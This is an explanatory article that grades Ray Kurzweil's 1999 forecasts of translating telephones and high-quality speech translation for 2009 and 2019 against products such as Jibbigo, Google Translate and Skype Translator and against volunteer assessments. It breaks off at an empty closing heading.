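# Ray Kurzweil's Predictions of Translating Telephones and Speech Interfaces for 2009 and 2019, Scored

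## The book, the technology and the graders

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who has been publishing forecasts about computers for specific years since around 1990. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and speech technology features heavily in the first two. He predicted that in 2009 people would commonly talk across languages through a "translating telephone", which lets each person hear the other in their own language, and would produce most of their text by dictation. By 2019, they would routinely use high-quality speech translation and control their computers largely by voice. Kurzweil and several groups of outsiders have graded these forecasts, with very different results.

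### The form of the forecasts

In the chapter on 2009, Kurzweil writes "It is now 2009" and describes the year in the present tense. He takes one subject at a time, including computers, education, communication, business, warfare, medicine and philosophy. He attaches no probability to any statement. A few statements include a number that can be checked: a $1,000 personal computer performs about a trillion calculations per second, at least half of all transactions take place online, and the average household has more than a hundred computers. But most depend on a word such as "commonly", "routinely" or "typically", and Kurzweil doesn't say what share of people would satisfy it. He also repeats some claims in different words. Dictation appears under computers, education and the arts, with different wording each time, so anyone who wants to score it has to pick a version first.

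Each chapter ends with a conversation between Kurzweil and Molly, an invented reader who lives in the year in question. She tells him how his predictions turned out, and complains about the translating telephones, among other things. The conversations are partly comic, but at one point Kurzweil tells her that his predictions were "fairly conservative" and rested on "technologies and trends I could touch and feel". He therefore meant the chapters as forecasts, and it is hard to excuse them later as mere scenarios.

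A prediction that people will commonly use a device combines three claims: that people will be able to get it by the date (availability), that it will work as Kurzweil described (quality), and that as many people will use it as his wording implies (common use). For speech technology, some of these claims held and others did not. A phone app that went on sale in time but translated badly and found few users would pass on availability and fail on the other two.

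### Dates, companies and earlier forecasts

Kurzweil derived his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that the price, speed and capacity of information technology improve exponentially and at a quickening pace. He argues that this trend continues past the limits of any one kind of hardware because engineers then develop another, as they did in moving from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. In the book, he says computer speed doubled every three years in the early twentieth century, every two years in the 1950s and 1960s, and every twelve months in the late 1990s. At one doubling a year, speed grows about a thousandfold in a decade and about a millionfold in two. Kurzweil also estimated that the most advanced computers of the day were roughly a million times simpler than the human brain, give or take a factor of ten or a hundred. Twenty doublings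 would make up that difference, which fits his date of around 2020 for a computer with the brain's speed and memory.

The law concerns the cost of calculation. Using it to predict that people would commonly use translating telephones in 2009 also requires assuming that cheap calculation will make translation good enough and that people will then want it. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) conceded that nobody can predict which project, company or technical standard will win in the market. He didn't include public demand for a product among these unpredictable things, though it seems to belong there.

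Kurzweil argues that inventors mostly fail because they release their products too early or too late, and he began collecting data on technology to time his own. The Christian Science Monitor's March 1999 review, *'Human' machines*, reported that he had founded, built and sold four companies in the previous 25 years. He also devised the first large-vocabulary speech recognition software on the market, so he knew the technology at first hand and had reasons to want it to succeed. By his own account, he had been showing a prototype of a translating telephone since 2008. In 2010 he cited a dictation app from Nuance as evidence for his forecasts, and Nuance had once been his first major company, Kurzweil Computer Products. His reputation as a forecaster had by then become a business asset too. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes Singularity University, which he set up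 with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and which charged executives $15,000 for nine days of training in exponential technologies. He therefore stood to gain from giving his own predictions high grades, though that doesn't make the grades wrong.

Kurzweil had been writing about translating telephones for years before 1999. According to the article on *The Age of Intelligent Machines* at Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, he predicted in that 1990 book that one would exist by 2010. *Machine Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1991), a column for the Library Journal, is a mock history of computing as seen from 2020. In it, engineers demonstrate the first effective translating telephones in the late 1990s, and telephone companies begin selling the service in the following decade. It works decently for English, Japanese and a few European languages, but much worse for others. People don't use the devices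 routinely until 2020, and the choice of languages is still limited then.

The 1999 book is bolder than Kurzweil's earlier column. In the book, he predicts that translating telephones will be commonly used "for many language pairs" in 2009, about a decade before the date the column gave for routine use. Either he had become more optimistic or he hadn't kept the two timetables consistent.

### The cascade

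A speech-to-speech translation system turns speech in one language into speech in another. For most of the period between the book and 2019, engineers built these systems as a cascade of three programs run in sequence.

The first program does speech recognition. In the classic design it cuts the recording into slices of around a hundredth of a second, measures the frequencies in each slice, and looks for the sequence of words W that makes

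P(A | W) × P(W)

as large as possible, where A stands for the recording. The left-hand factor measures how well the sounds fit the words. The right-hand one measures how likely anybody is to utter those words in that order, which engineers estimate from large collections of text, and it is the reason why a recogniser will write "two tickets" and not "too tickets", although the two sound the same. Software that can do this with naturally flowing speech, without pauses between the words, goes by the name of continuous speech recognition (CSR). Dictation needs nothing beyond this step.

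The recogniser's text goes to a translation program. Around 2009 the leading systems built their output from stored phrases taken from existing human translations. In the later 2010s these systems gave way to neural machine translation, in which developers train a single neural network on pairs of sentences. The third program, a speech synthesiser, reads the translation aloud.

Only text passes from one program to the next, so later programs can't go back to the recording to correct a mistake. If the recogniser drops the word "not", the translation program will produce a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. The listener, who doesn't know the speaker's language, has little chance of noticing.

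Suppose that recognition preserves the meaning of 90% of sentences, and that translation preserves the meaning of 90% of the sentences it receives intact. Then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so about 81% of sentences survive both steps, even with a perfect synthesiser. Two programs that each fail one time in ten make a telephone that fails nearly one time in five. In a conversation this adds up quickly: the chance that ten sentences in a row all come through is 0.81^10, or about 12%. (People do repair misunderstandings by repeating themselves, which helps, and which also makes the thing tiresome to use.)

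The calculation assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent, and they may not be. Long, rambling sentences are hard for both programs, and when both fail on the same sentences, the share they both handle correctly rises above 81%, to at most 90%. The share can also fall below 81%, because a translation program measured on clean written text will do worse on raw transcripts of speech, which have false starts and missing punctuation. If its success rate drops from 90% to 80% on such transcripts, the cascade's rate drops to 72%. Kurzweil had seen the basic difficulty by 1991, when he wrote of his imagined telephones that both the recognitions and the translations were "far from perfect".

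Engineers usually report recognition quality as a word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Even a low rate can leave errors in many sentences. At 5%, with errors scattered at random, a ten-word sentence has about a 60% chance of having every word right (0.95^10). Many errors are harmless, such as "a" for "the", so the word error rate alone doesn't measure how often the meaning is preserved.

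Kurzweil's term "language user interface" (LUI) means a way of operating a computer by speaking to it in ordinary language. Such a system has to recognise the words and then work out what the speaker wants. It can make mistakes at either step, so errors can compound here too.

### Kurzweil's own grades

Kurzweil has totted up his results for 2009 at least twice. In January 2010 he counted 108 predictions and judged 102 of them, or 94%, correct or "essentially correct". In the longer essay, which bears the date October 2010, he counted 147:

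| Grade | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

He adds the top two rows together and reports 127 out of 147, or 86%.

Kurzweil grades a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but he thought it likely to do so in the next year or couple of years. He defends this grade by citing his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor about whether a computer will, by 2029, pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. If a computer passed in 2033, Kurzweil says, Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil's picture of the future would still have been essentially right, since his critics believe he is off by decades or centuries. He adds that he specified the predictions by decade, not by year.

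This has some merit as a point about the general direction of technology, but it is an odd way to grade predictions. A grader in 2010 is making a new forecast, about 2011 and 2012, and counting it as a success in advance. The approach also fits badly with a chapter that begins by stating what year it is.

Kurzweil graded some of his predictions strictly and others generously. He had written that diagnosis "almost always" involves a computer system working alongside the doctor, and he marked this only "partially correct" because such systems were common but not that widespread. But to defend his claim that people typically have a dozen computers on and around their bodies, he argued that a device whose chip has several processing cores contains several computers.

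The essay is dated October 2010, but Kurzweil cites a memory module that Samsung announced that December, so he must have kept revising the text. Some of the products he offers as evidence for 2009 came out long after the deadline, so each release date has to be checked.

The score also depends on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil's chapter says in a single sentence that individuals primarily use portable computers and that these have become dramatically lighter and thinner. The essay counted that sentence as two predictions, both correct. Splitting can raise a score considerably. If a paragraph contains one bold claim that failed and three modest ones that held, it is a miss or at best partially correct as a single prediction, but scores 75% as four. Splitting can also lower a score, because if three statements depend on a fourth that is false, one mistake counts as four.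 Kurzweil's longer list scored lower than his shorter one, since between January and October he added 39 predictions to the total and only 25 to the successes.

### The volunteer assessments

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, ran the largest outside assessments, with volunteers he recruited through LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. For the 2009 predictions, he split the chapter into 172 statements. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, a post on his methods, reports that eighteen people volunteered and nine submitted ratings. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they could on a scale from 1 (true) through 3 (cannot decide) to 5 (false).

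Armstrong's instructions gave Kurzweil two extra years, until the end of 2011, for his predictions to come true. The raters had to decide for themselves what "routinely" or "most" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and they were not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. They were to count trivial statements in full.

The nine raters produced 531 ratings. Armstrong (2013) reported in *Assessing Kurzweil*, the companion post on the results, that 42% of them were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% "false" or "weakly false", with the rest undecided. One rater assessed all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of the data, but the results barely changed when Armstrong gave each of the nine equal weight. A separate group on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works, was harsher, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong concluded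 that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

The scores from two groups with nearly the same instructions differed by a dozen points, which suggests that the results depend heavily on who does the rating. The first assessment also had only about three ratings per statement (531 ratings for 172 statements), so it provides some evidence about the chapter as a whole but little about any one sentence in it.

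Readers raised further doubts in the comments under the original LessWrong post, *Assessing Kurzweil*. One rater had marked the statement that intelligent roads were in use for long-distance travel as false, and the next statement, that local roads were still mostly conventional, as true. Kurzweil therefore got half the credit for predicting that local roads wouldn't change. Another commenter suspected that the raters didn't know the latest products and that Kurzweil believed those products were more widespread than they were.

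Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 chapter in spring 2020, using 105 statements. In his call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told them to judge the world as it stood in 2019 and ignore the effects of Covid-19, which had just moved classes and meetings online. This time he told them to follow their intuition where the wording was ambiguous, and the instructions don't mention a two-year extension. Thirty-four people returned 3,078 ratings, about 29 per statement, which is a far better basis for judging single claims. Armstrong also published the average and spread of the ratings for each statement.

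Kurzweil did much worse in the second assessment, with more than half of the predictions strongly wrong. Because the rules had changed since the first assessment, the drop doesn't cleanly measure how much harder it is to predict twenty years ahead than ten. The chapter's subject matter also affected the result. Every rater chose "false" for five statements, all about three-dimensional telephone calls or simulated touch. Looking back at the first assessment in 2020, one commenter thought that Kurzweil had generally done much better on software than on hardware and biology, and gave speech recognition and translation apps as examples of forecasts that had come true only in the previous few years.

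## The translating telephone predicted for 2009

### The wording

In the 2009 chapter, a person using a translating telephone speaks English while "your Japanese friend hears you in Japanese", and translation also works in the other direction. Kurzweil predicted that the technology would be "commonly used for many language pairs" and "a routine capability of an individual's personal computer". For the prediction to be correct, ordinary people's computers have to translate calls in both directions between many pairs of languages, and people have to commonly use them for this.

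Kurzweil made almost the same prediction in his passage on disabilities, where he says that deaf people commonly carry "listening machines" that display what others are saying as text. The machines also translate speech as people talk, so hearing people "commonly" use them too. A listening machine is easier to build than a translating telephone because it only has to translate in one direction, and it can show the result on a screen. Someone could use it to follow a lecture in a foreign language. But for the prediction to come true, just as many people have to use it.

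The Christian Science Monitor's March 1999 review described a stronger version of the prediction, in which the translating telephone would be "perfected" within ten years and a Japanese friend would hear Japanese "in your voice". Neither detail appears in the sentences that Kurzweil later graded. The reviewer had interviewed him at his office and may have picked them up there. "Perfected" is surely too strong, since Molly complains about the devices in the book. It seems fairer to require only a device that usually gets the meaning across, in any voice. Still, the review shows that one attentive reader in 1999 took Kurzweil to be promising much more than a talking phrasebook.

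### The decade before the deadline

Kurzweil's idea of a translating telephone was not new, but he added a date by which people would commonly use it. A research consortium had publicly demonstrated phone translation between English, German and Japanese in 1992. Silberman's *Talking to Strangers* (2000), a feature in Wired magazine, cites a 1998 BusinessWeek item in which AT&T and a Japanese research institute expected to have a prototype telephone for translating calls between Japanese and English by the end of 1999. In January 2000 President Clinton promised that researchers would "soon" deliver devices that translate as fast as people speak.

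The laboratory systems of the time were far from that. At Carnegie Mellon University, Silberman tried Janus, a speech translator from the computer scientist Alex Waibel's group. He made travel arrangements in English with a student across the room who played a German travel agent. Janus worked well as long as he kept to travel, usually preserving the gist but losing the tone. When he brought up astrophysics, the word came out as "Mastercard". Such systems worked best when the conversation stayed within a narrow subject that their designers had prepared for, a limit that a telephone for friends can't impose.

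Kurzweil's statements became more cautious as 2009 approached. Kurzweil (2006) said that a speech translation system from one of his companies would be "a routine feature of your cell phones early in the next decade". In June 2008, an interviewer for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz read him the sentence about translating telephones and asked about progress. Digital Minds Blog (2008) has a fuller record of his answers. He said his company had a phone that could photograph printed documents in seven languages and would soon translate them. He also said it had a prototype for translating speech, which would be a product "in the next 1-2 years".

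That meant a launch between the middle of 2009 and the middle of 2010. Even on schedule, the product would hardly have had time to become widely used by the end of 2009. In a piece written at the very beginning of 2009 and available on the blog Raritania (2012), a reviewer thought some of Kurzweil's other forecasts might be only slightly late, but called telephone call translation "clearly much further off".

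### Kurzweil's evidence

In the 2010 essay, Kurzweil graded the translating telephone "essentially correct", meaning that it was late but would soon come true. He graded the translating listening machine "correct".

His earliest example is MASTOR, IBM's program for two-way translation of free-form speech between English and Arabic. IBM delivered it in 2006 to the United States Joint Forces Command, for laptops that military personnel would use to talk with Iraqi forces and citizens. This is good evidence that a portable computer could translate speech three years before the predicted date, but little evidence about whether anyone, even the army, used one routinely. Waibel said in Carnegie Mellon's release *Researchers produce first Iraqi-to-English speech-to-speech translation app* (2010) that technology of this sort had "never been fully deployed in Iraq".

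Much of the rest of the list was not for sale in 2009: Kurzweil's own prototype, a prototype from the company Fluential, a proof of concept from the company Novauris, and a head-mounted display that NEC planned to release in late 2010. He also mentions two apps that use the phone's camera to translate printed text rather than speech.

That leaves two products. Sakhr Software launched a spoken Arabic translator for BlackBerry and iPhone in June 2009, and Jibbigo, an iPhone app for Spanish and English from a start-up Waibel had founded, followed in October. Kurzweil concedes in the same essay that "as of June 2009, there were no translating telephones commercially available". This seems to conflict with the date he gives for Sakhr, but either way, nobody could buy one until about halfway through the target year.

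By the end of December, the phone products on his list covered two language pairs, Spanish with English and Arabic with presumably English, which is too few to count as "many". Jibbigo didn't yet offer English–Japanese, the pair in Kurzweil's example. That version came out in January 2010, according to the company announcement on Translator's Diary (2010).

That version also provides the main evidence that people liked the app. Kurzweil writes that Jibbigo became the number one iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch in Tokyo. According to the announcement, it was the number-one *grossing* app, and the most downloaded in the travel category. A grossing chart ranks apps by the money they take in, so a paid app can top it with far fewer users than a popular free one. Kurzweil adds that the technology site Gizmodo named Jibbigo a "best iPhone app" in April 2010. Judging by the link he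 supplies, this means it appeared in a weekly round-up. This evidence suggests real demand, but it dates from after the deadline and includes no user numbers.

### What Jibbigo could do

The first version of Jibbigo ran on the iPhone 3GS, introduced in 2009, and had a vocabulary of about 40,000 words. Carnegie Mellon University's *How Do You Say...?* describes it as a general translator tuned particularly to travellers and doctors. This was a large advance on Janus, which in 2000 was limited to prepared subjects. The user spoke a sentence or two, and the phone spoke a translation. The other person then replied into the same phone, which translated the reply.

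Jibbigo also displayed the words it had recognised beside the translation. Its developers Eck, Lane and colleagues explain that users could correct a wrong word by hand or type it. This helped with the main weakness of a cascade, unnoticed recognition errors, because speakers could see if "train" had been recognised as "rain". Neither person could easily catch a bad translation, though, since each knew only one of the two languages.

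Jibbigo ran entirely on the phone and needed no internet connection, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), where Waibel was also a professor. This was an advantage for tourists worried about the price of data abroad. It also shows how little the app had to do with telephony, since a system that translates calls has to put the translation on the line, often between people in different countries. Callers also can't look at each other's screens or see from a puzzled face that something has gone wrong. Jibbigo did not translate calls, and it also ran on the iPod touch, which isn't a telephone.

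Kurzweil's sentence doesn't say the two friends are far apart, but he did call the device a telephone, and in his 1991 column about the future, telephone companies sold the service. An interpreting app that two people pass back and forth across a table is useful, and it is closer to his description than anything else on sale in 2009, but it isn't what most readers would have pictured.

The two grades also contradict each other. Kurzweil writes that the listening machine "refers to a 'translating telephone'" and bases both grades on the same app, Jibbigo, which by the time of the essay translated between English and Spanish, Chinese, Japanese or Iraqi Arabic. By grading the translating telephone "essentially correct", he concedes that it was not yet in common use at the end of 2009, so "correct" can't be right for the listening machine. He offers no separate evidence that hearing people commonly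 used listening machines.

### Google's Conversation Mode

Kurzweil's grade of "essentially correct" was partly a new forecast, so later products can count in its favour. In a March 2012 reply to a critic, reprinted in 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), he said the grade covered predictions that "came true in 2010 or 2011". His 2010 essay had already quoted Google's plan to combine speech recognition with its translation service, and Google did so in those years.

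Google put its Translate app on Android phones in January 2010, with voice input for single words and phrases. On 12 January 2011 it added Conversation Mode, which Google (2011) described as "an experimental feature that's still in its earliest stages". The mode handled only English and Spanish, although the app could translate text in 53 languages. It too was meant for two people sharing one device in the same place. Google said it would help the user talk with "a nearby person", and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google Translate on Android gets experimental Conversation Mode* (2011), users pressed an icon for their language, spoke, and let the phone's speaker play the translation.

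Google warned that regional accents, background noise or rapid speech could cause the service to fail. These are common in conversation, especially for travellers in a station or market. eWeek reported that another technology site, ReadWriteWeb, had called the service a gimmick because of these problems.

On 13 October, Google (2011) raised the number of languages to 14, including Japanese, Mandarin, Korean, Russian and Turkish, which made 91 pairs if users could combine any two. Conversation Mode was still in alpha, an early test version, and still had trouble with noise and accents. Users could now correct the recognised text before the app translated it, as Jibbigo's users already could. Jibbigo had also added languages. Writing for Carnegie Mellon in 2011, Ducassi listed seven and mentioned that the app had been useful during relief work in Japan.

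This strongly supports one part of Kurzweil's grade. By the end of 2011, anybody with a suitable Android phone could download a two-way speech translator for many language pairs, including English and Japanese. He was about two years early, which is quite good for a ten-year forecast. The rest of the grade has less support. Google said that people in more than 150 countries used the Translate app daily, but it gave no figure for Conversation Mode, and most of the app's features had nothing to do with conversation. Kurzweil was also stricter elsewhere about unfinished technology. Google called Conversation Mode experimental, and in the 2012 reply he says that he graded self-driving cars as wrong because they were "still experimental today", even though Google's cars had covered 200,000 miles.

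### The dispute over "commonly used"

In January 2010, Michael Anissimov, who wrote the blog Accelerating Future, listed seven of the 2009 predictions as apparently wrong. He seems to have admired Kurzweil but wanted futurists to be accountable, and he complained that he hadn't "seen Kurzweil straight-up admit that he was wrong". Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to pick seven predictions out of 108, and that reviewers should avoid "myopic interpretations" of his words and current reality. He defended the translating telephone prediction by pointing to the smartphone apps from the end of 2009.

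Selection bias is a fair objection to estimating Kurzweil's overall accuracy from seven examples, but it has no bearing on whether a particular prediction failed. In the essay, Kurzweil also shifts the question by describing the criticism as one about "the existence of" translating telephone technology by 2009. Apps that went on sale in October show that the technology existed, but not that people were commonly using it.

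Kurzweil points out that he predicted the technology would be "commonly used", not ubiquitous, though he allows that "one could argue how 'common' its use is". "Commonly used" does mean something less than ubiquitous, but that doesn't show that a product that has just come out qualifies. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suspected that he calls anything commercially available "common", regardless of how many people have it, and the translating telephone fits that suspicion well.

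An app that had been out for less than three months, in one language pair and on the newest iPhone, could have reached only a small part of the people who need to talk to someone whose language they don't share, such as tourists, immigrants and aid workers, by the end of 2009. It would therefore fall short even if "commonly used" meant common among those people, a more generous reading that may be right because most people rarely have that need.

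John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, discussed Kurzweil's reply to Anissimov in an article for IEEE Spectrum. He found it hard to reconcile Kurzweil's complaint about myopic readings with "lawyerly defenses" that depend on precise wording. Because Kurzweil stresses timing, Rennie also asked how useful his forecasts would have been to a business. He thought a company could be in trouble if it had taken them at face value and staked its products on "widespread real-time speech translation." Waibel's start-up is a partial counterexample, since it entered the market in autumn 2009 and soon topped a sales chart. But it did well as one of the first sellers of a novelty. A company that needed translation to be widespread already, such as one planning a service for existing users, would have found few of them.

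In March 2012, Alex Knapp reviewed twelve of the predictions in Forbes and found most of them wrong. In a reply reprinted by 33rd Square, Kurzweil defended the translating telephone prediction by saying that speech recognition and translation software both "work quite well", so apps combining them "are popular apps today". The inference is incomplete, because two programs that each work quite well can make a rather poor interpreter when one feeds the other. He was also describing 2012, which was later than even his own extended deadline. The New Atlantis added that Kurzweil had cited a detailed report on his accuracy without mentioning that he wrote it. That is a little unfair, since he calls it "my report" later in the reply, though his first mention of it does read like a reference to someone else's work.

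Armstrong's write-ups give no separate score for translating telephones, and such a score would rest on too few of his volunteers' ratings to be very reliable. His instructions to the volunteers are more helpful for judging the prediction. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, he asked them to judge predictions by conditions in the United States unless another place was named, so Jibbigo's success in Japan would not count. He also asked them to read vague words as a reader in 1999 would have, and The Christian Science Monitor's reviewer, for example, had imagined a perfected telephone.

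On availability, Kurzweil was partly right for 2009, when people could buy a two-way speech translator for a couple of language pairs, and largely right by late 2011. On quality, the products fell short of his description, because they worked face to face, a sentence or two at a time, and Google warned that ordinary noise could stop its translator from working. The predictions failed most clearly on common use. In his own essay, just before he discusses translating listening machines, Kurzweil grades the prediction that deaf people commonly use listening machines to read what others are saying. He marks it only "partially correct", because the technology existed but its use by deaf people was "not yet 'common'". The same reasoning suggests that both translation predictions should be graded partially correct, in which case neither would count towards his 86%.

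## High-quality speech translation predicted for 2019

For 2019, Kurzweil predicted that "routinely available" communication technology would include "high-quality speech-to-speech language translation for most common language pairs". This is easier to meet than his 2009 predictions in that the technology has to be easy to get but doesn't have to be widely used. It doesn't have to work over the telephone either, so an app for two people at the same table would count. But the translation has to be high quality. In the 2009 chapter, Kurzweil never says how good the translations will be, and Molly's telephones are "constantly screwing up".

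"Most common language pairs" could mean most of the common pairs or the pairs that are most common, but either reading excludes rare languages. "High-quality" is vaguer, though a June 2011 HuffPost interview, *Ray Kurzweil on Translation Technology*, helps define it. Kurzweil said that speech translation was already adequate for small talk or business discussions but couldn't yet capture the subtlety of what people say. He expected machines to translate as well as humans by 2029. A fair standard for 2019 is therefore somewhere between translation adequate for small talk and translation as good as a human interpreter's.

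The interviewer told Kurzweil he had predicted that spoken translation would be "common by the year 2019", which is stronger than the book's claim about availability. Kurzweil replied, "I wouldn't say it's quite common yet even though the application exists". This is a sensible answer, but it's hard to reconcile with the "correct" rating he had given his prediction about translating listening machines only eight months earlier.

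### From stored phrases to neural networks

At the time of the interview, Google Translate still used phrase-based translation. Le and Schuster (2016) explain in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* that this method breaks a sentence into words and phrases and translates them largely independently. For example, the German sentence "Ich habe den Zug verpasst" means "I missed the train", but its word-for-word translation is "I have the train missed". A phrase-based program might have stored "I have" for "ich habe", "the train" for "den Zug" and "missed" for "verpasst". It then has to arrange the pieces, partly by checking which order looks most like normal English.

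This is manageable in a five-word sentence, but German can put many words between "habe" and "verpasst", so the program has to connect words that are far apart. It also has to choose between meanings with little context, since "Zug" can mean a train, a draught or a chess move.

A neural translator handles the sentence as a whole. One network, the encoder, turns each German word into a list of numbers (a vector) that also reflects the words around it. A second network, the decoder, writes the English one word at a time. Before each word, a part called attention gives every German word a score *s* for its relevance to the next English word, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

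weight of word t = exp(s_t) / [exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_5)]

Suppose the decoder has written "I" and the scores for the five German words are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 3. Then "verpasst" gets 78% of the weight, "habe" gets 11%, and the other three get about 4% each. The decoder receives the weighted average of the five vectors, which is mostly "verpasst" with some of "habe", which marks the past tense, so "missed" becomes a likely next word. The program has used the word at the end of the German sentence without a separate reordering step.

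The probability of the whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words:

P(I) × P(missed | I) × P(the | I missed) × P(train | I missed the)

Each factor also depends on the German sentence. In training, engineers adjust the network's internal numbers to make human-written translations more probable.

The first encoder-decoder systems had to compress the entire sentence into one internal state, and their translations broke down on long sentences, according to Google slides from 2017. Researchers fixed this in 2014 by adding attention, which gave the decoder access to the encoder's output for every word.

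### Google's 2016 test

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, built a large translator of this kind, with eight layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder. It split rare words into fragments, such as "feud" into "fe" and "ud", to handle words outside a fixed vocabulary. They asked people fluent in both languages to compare its translations with those of Google's phrase-based system and of human translators. They used 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each language pair. A score of 6 meant a perfect translation, 4 meant that most of the meaning survived, perhaps with grammar mistakes, and 0 meant nonsense.

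| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Gap to human closed | Gap to 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% | 31% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% | 25% |

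The paper's headline result, that the neural system reduced translation errors by about 60%, is based on raters' scores rather than a count of errors. It comes from the percentages in the fifth column, which show how much of the gap between the old system and the human translators the new system closed. The last column uses the same scores but measures the gap between the old system and a perfect 6, of which the new system closed between a quarter and a half. That is still a very large improvement for one change of method. But raters gave the human translators only about 5 out of 6, so nearly matching them on this test was less of an achievement than it seems.

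The test also used isolated, fairly simple written sentences, which are much easier to translate than speech. Le and Schuster warned that the system still dropped words and mistranslated names, and that machine translation was "by no means solved".

Google switched its Chinese-to-English service to the new system in September 2016, at about 18 million translations a day, and added nearly a hundred languages by August 2017. In November 2016, WinBuzzer (2016) reported that Microsoft had also introduced neural translation, for ten languages that made up over 80% of its translator's daily use. These systems have since been replaced. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the Transformer, a network that still uses attention but doesn't have to read a sentence one word at a time, so it trains much faster on parallel chips. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack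 and colleagues, 2026) describes today's Google Translate as a set of Transformer models with help from large language models.

### What travellers and callers could use in 2019

Skype, Microsoft's internet calling service, came closest to Kurzweil's original telephone. Its translator started with English and Spanish in December 2014. Both people had to be using Skype until December 2016, when Microsoft extended the feature to calls to mobiles and landlines, as eWeek's *Skype Translator Now Works on Calls to Landlines, Cell Phones* reported. The caller chose the languages and dialled an ordinary number. A recorded message then told the person who answered that Skype was recording the call to translate it. Skype supported nine spoken languages, including Mandarin, Arabic and Russian, but not yet Japanese, the language of Kurzweil's hypothetical friend. Fortune (2016) reported that the new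 feature was initially for people testing early versions of Windows. According to NDTV, Skype warned of short delays and recommended a headset.

Computers could translate calls to any telephone about seven years later than Kurzweil's chapter on 2009 predicted. The other translation products on sale by 2019 were for people in the same room.

Google's Pixel Buds, $159 earphones that went on sale in late 2017, offered translation in 40 languages, but only with Google's own Pixel phones. The wearer held a finger on the right earbud while speaking, and the phone played the translation aloud. To reply, the other person had to press a button on the wearer's phone. A reviewer for Tom's Guide tried this with a Swedish-speaking friend and found that they could understand each other. The main mistake was that "t.ex.", the Swedish abbreviation for "for example", came out as "Tex". Business Insider's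 *We put Google's new language-translation headphones to the test* covered ten languages. The earphones did very well on clearly spoken basic phrases but struggled with long sentences or several sentences in a row, and each translation took a few seconds.

In January 2019 Google added an "interpreter mode" to its Assistant, the program that answers spoken requests on its phones and speakers. It covered 27 languages but worked only on smart speakers and displays, so it was of little use to travelers finding their way around a foreign city. VentureBeat found it quick, but no exchange could last longer than 15 seconds. TechRadar (2019) tried it at a hotel's concierge desk in Las Vegas, where it worked "for the most part". On 12 December, Rincon (2019) announced in *Interpreter mode brings real-time translation to your phone* that it was coming to Android phones and iPhones worldwide with 44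 languages, or 946 pairs if users could combine any two.

This came less than three weeks before the deadline, but Kurzweil's prediction doesn't depend on it. The Google Translate app, which had a conversation mode, was already widely available on phones.

### Quality in 2019

These hands-on tests show that the products worked, but not how often they failed. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, measured failures more systematically between March 2019 and February 2020. They had Google Translate translate 20 typical hospital instructions into seven languages and asked native speakers to explain in English what each translation meant. The translations kept the original meaning in 82.5% of cases. The rate was highest for Spanish (94%), followed by Tagalog (90%), and was 82% for Chinese but only 55% for Armenian.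 One Armenian translation told patients that they could take an "anti-tank missile" for pain, instead of ibuprofen.

The Armenian figure comes from only two volunteers, and medical instructions contain drug names that rarely come up at a hotel desk. On the other hand, the test used written text, and a cascade would add speech recognition errors. If the recogniser preserved the meaning of 95% of sentences and the errors were independent, the Spanish rate would fall to about 89% and the Chinese rate to 78%. *Language Translation Apps in Health Care Settings* summarises an earlier simulated consultation before an operation, in which Google Translate was accurate for 72% of phrases from English into Mandarin and 67% in the other direction. It did better when people spoke slowly and clearly and used short phrases.

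Teach You Backwards' *Empirical Evaluation of Google Translate across 107 Languages* found that for nearly all pairs without English, Google translated into English first and then into the target language, which added another step where errors could occur. If Taira's rates held in both directions, a Spanish speaker's sentence would reach a Chinese listener intact about 77% of the time (0.94 × 0.82), before any recognition errors. The same evaluation had native speakers judge translations of 20 English expressions containing "out". On average, only about 45% were understandable. The test was harsh because it gave small languages the same weight as large ones and included phrases such as "like a bat out of hell". But people use idioms when they talk, and "out of milk" failed in about four languages out of five.

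Kurzweil was clearly right about the availability of speech translation in 2019 and partly right about its quality. A tourist could use a phone to book a room in Spanish and expect to be understood, but someone explaining a medical problem in Mandarin would have needed an interpreter. "Partially correct" seems a fair grade for the prediction as a whole, though a lenient grader could reasonably go higher for short, practical exchanges.

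This is still much better than the rest of the chapter. Armstrong's volunteers judged only 12% of the statements true and another 12% weakly true, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* In the paragraph just before the one on translation, Kurzweil predicted three-dimensional phone calls, which every volunteer marked false.

### Translated calls since 2019

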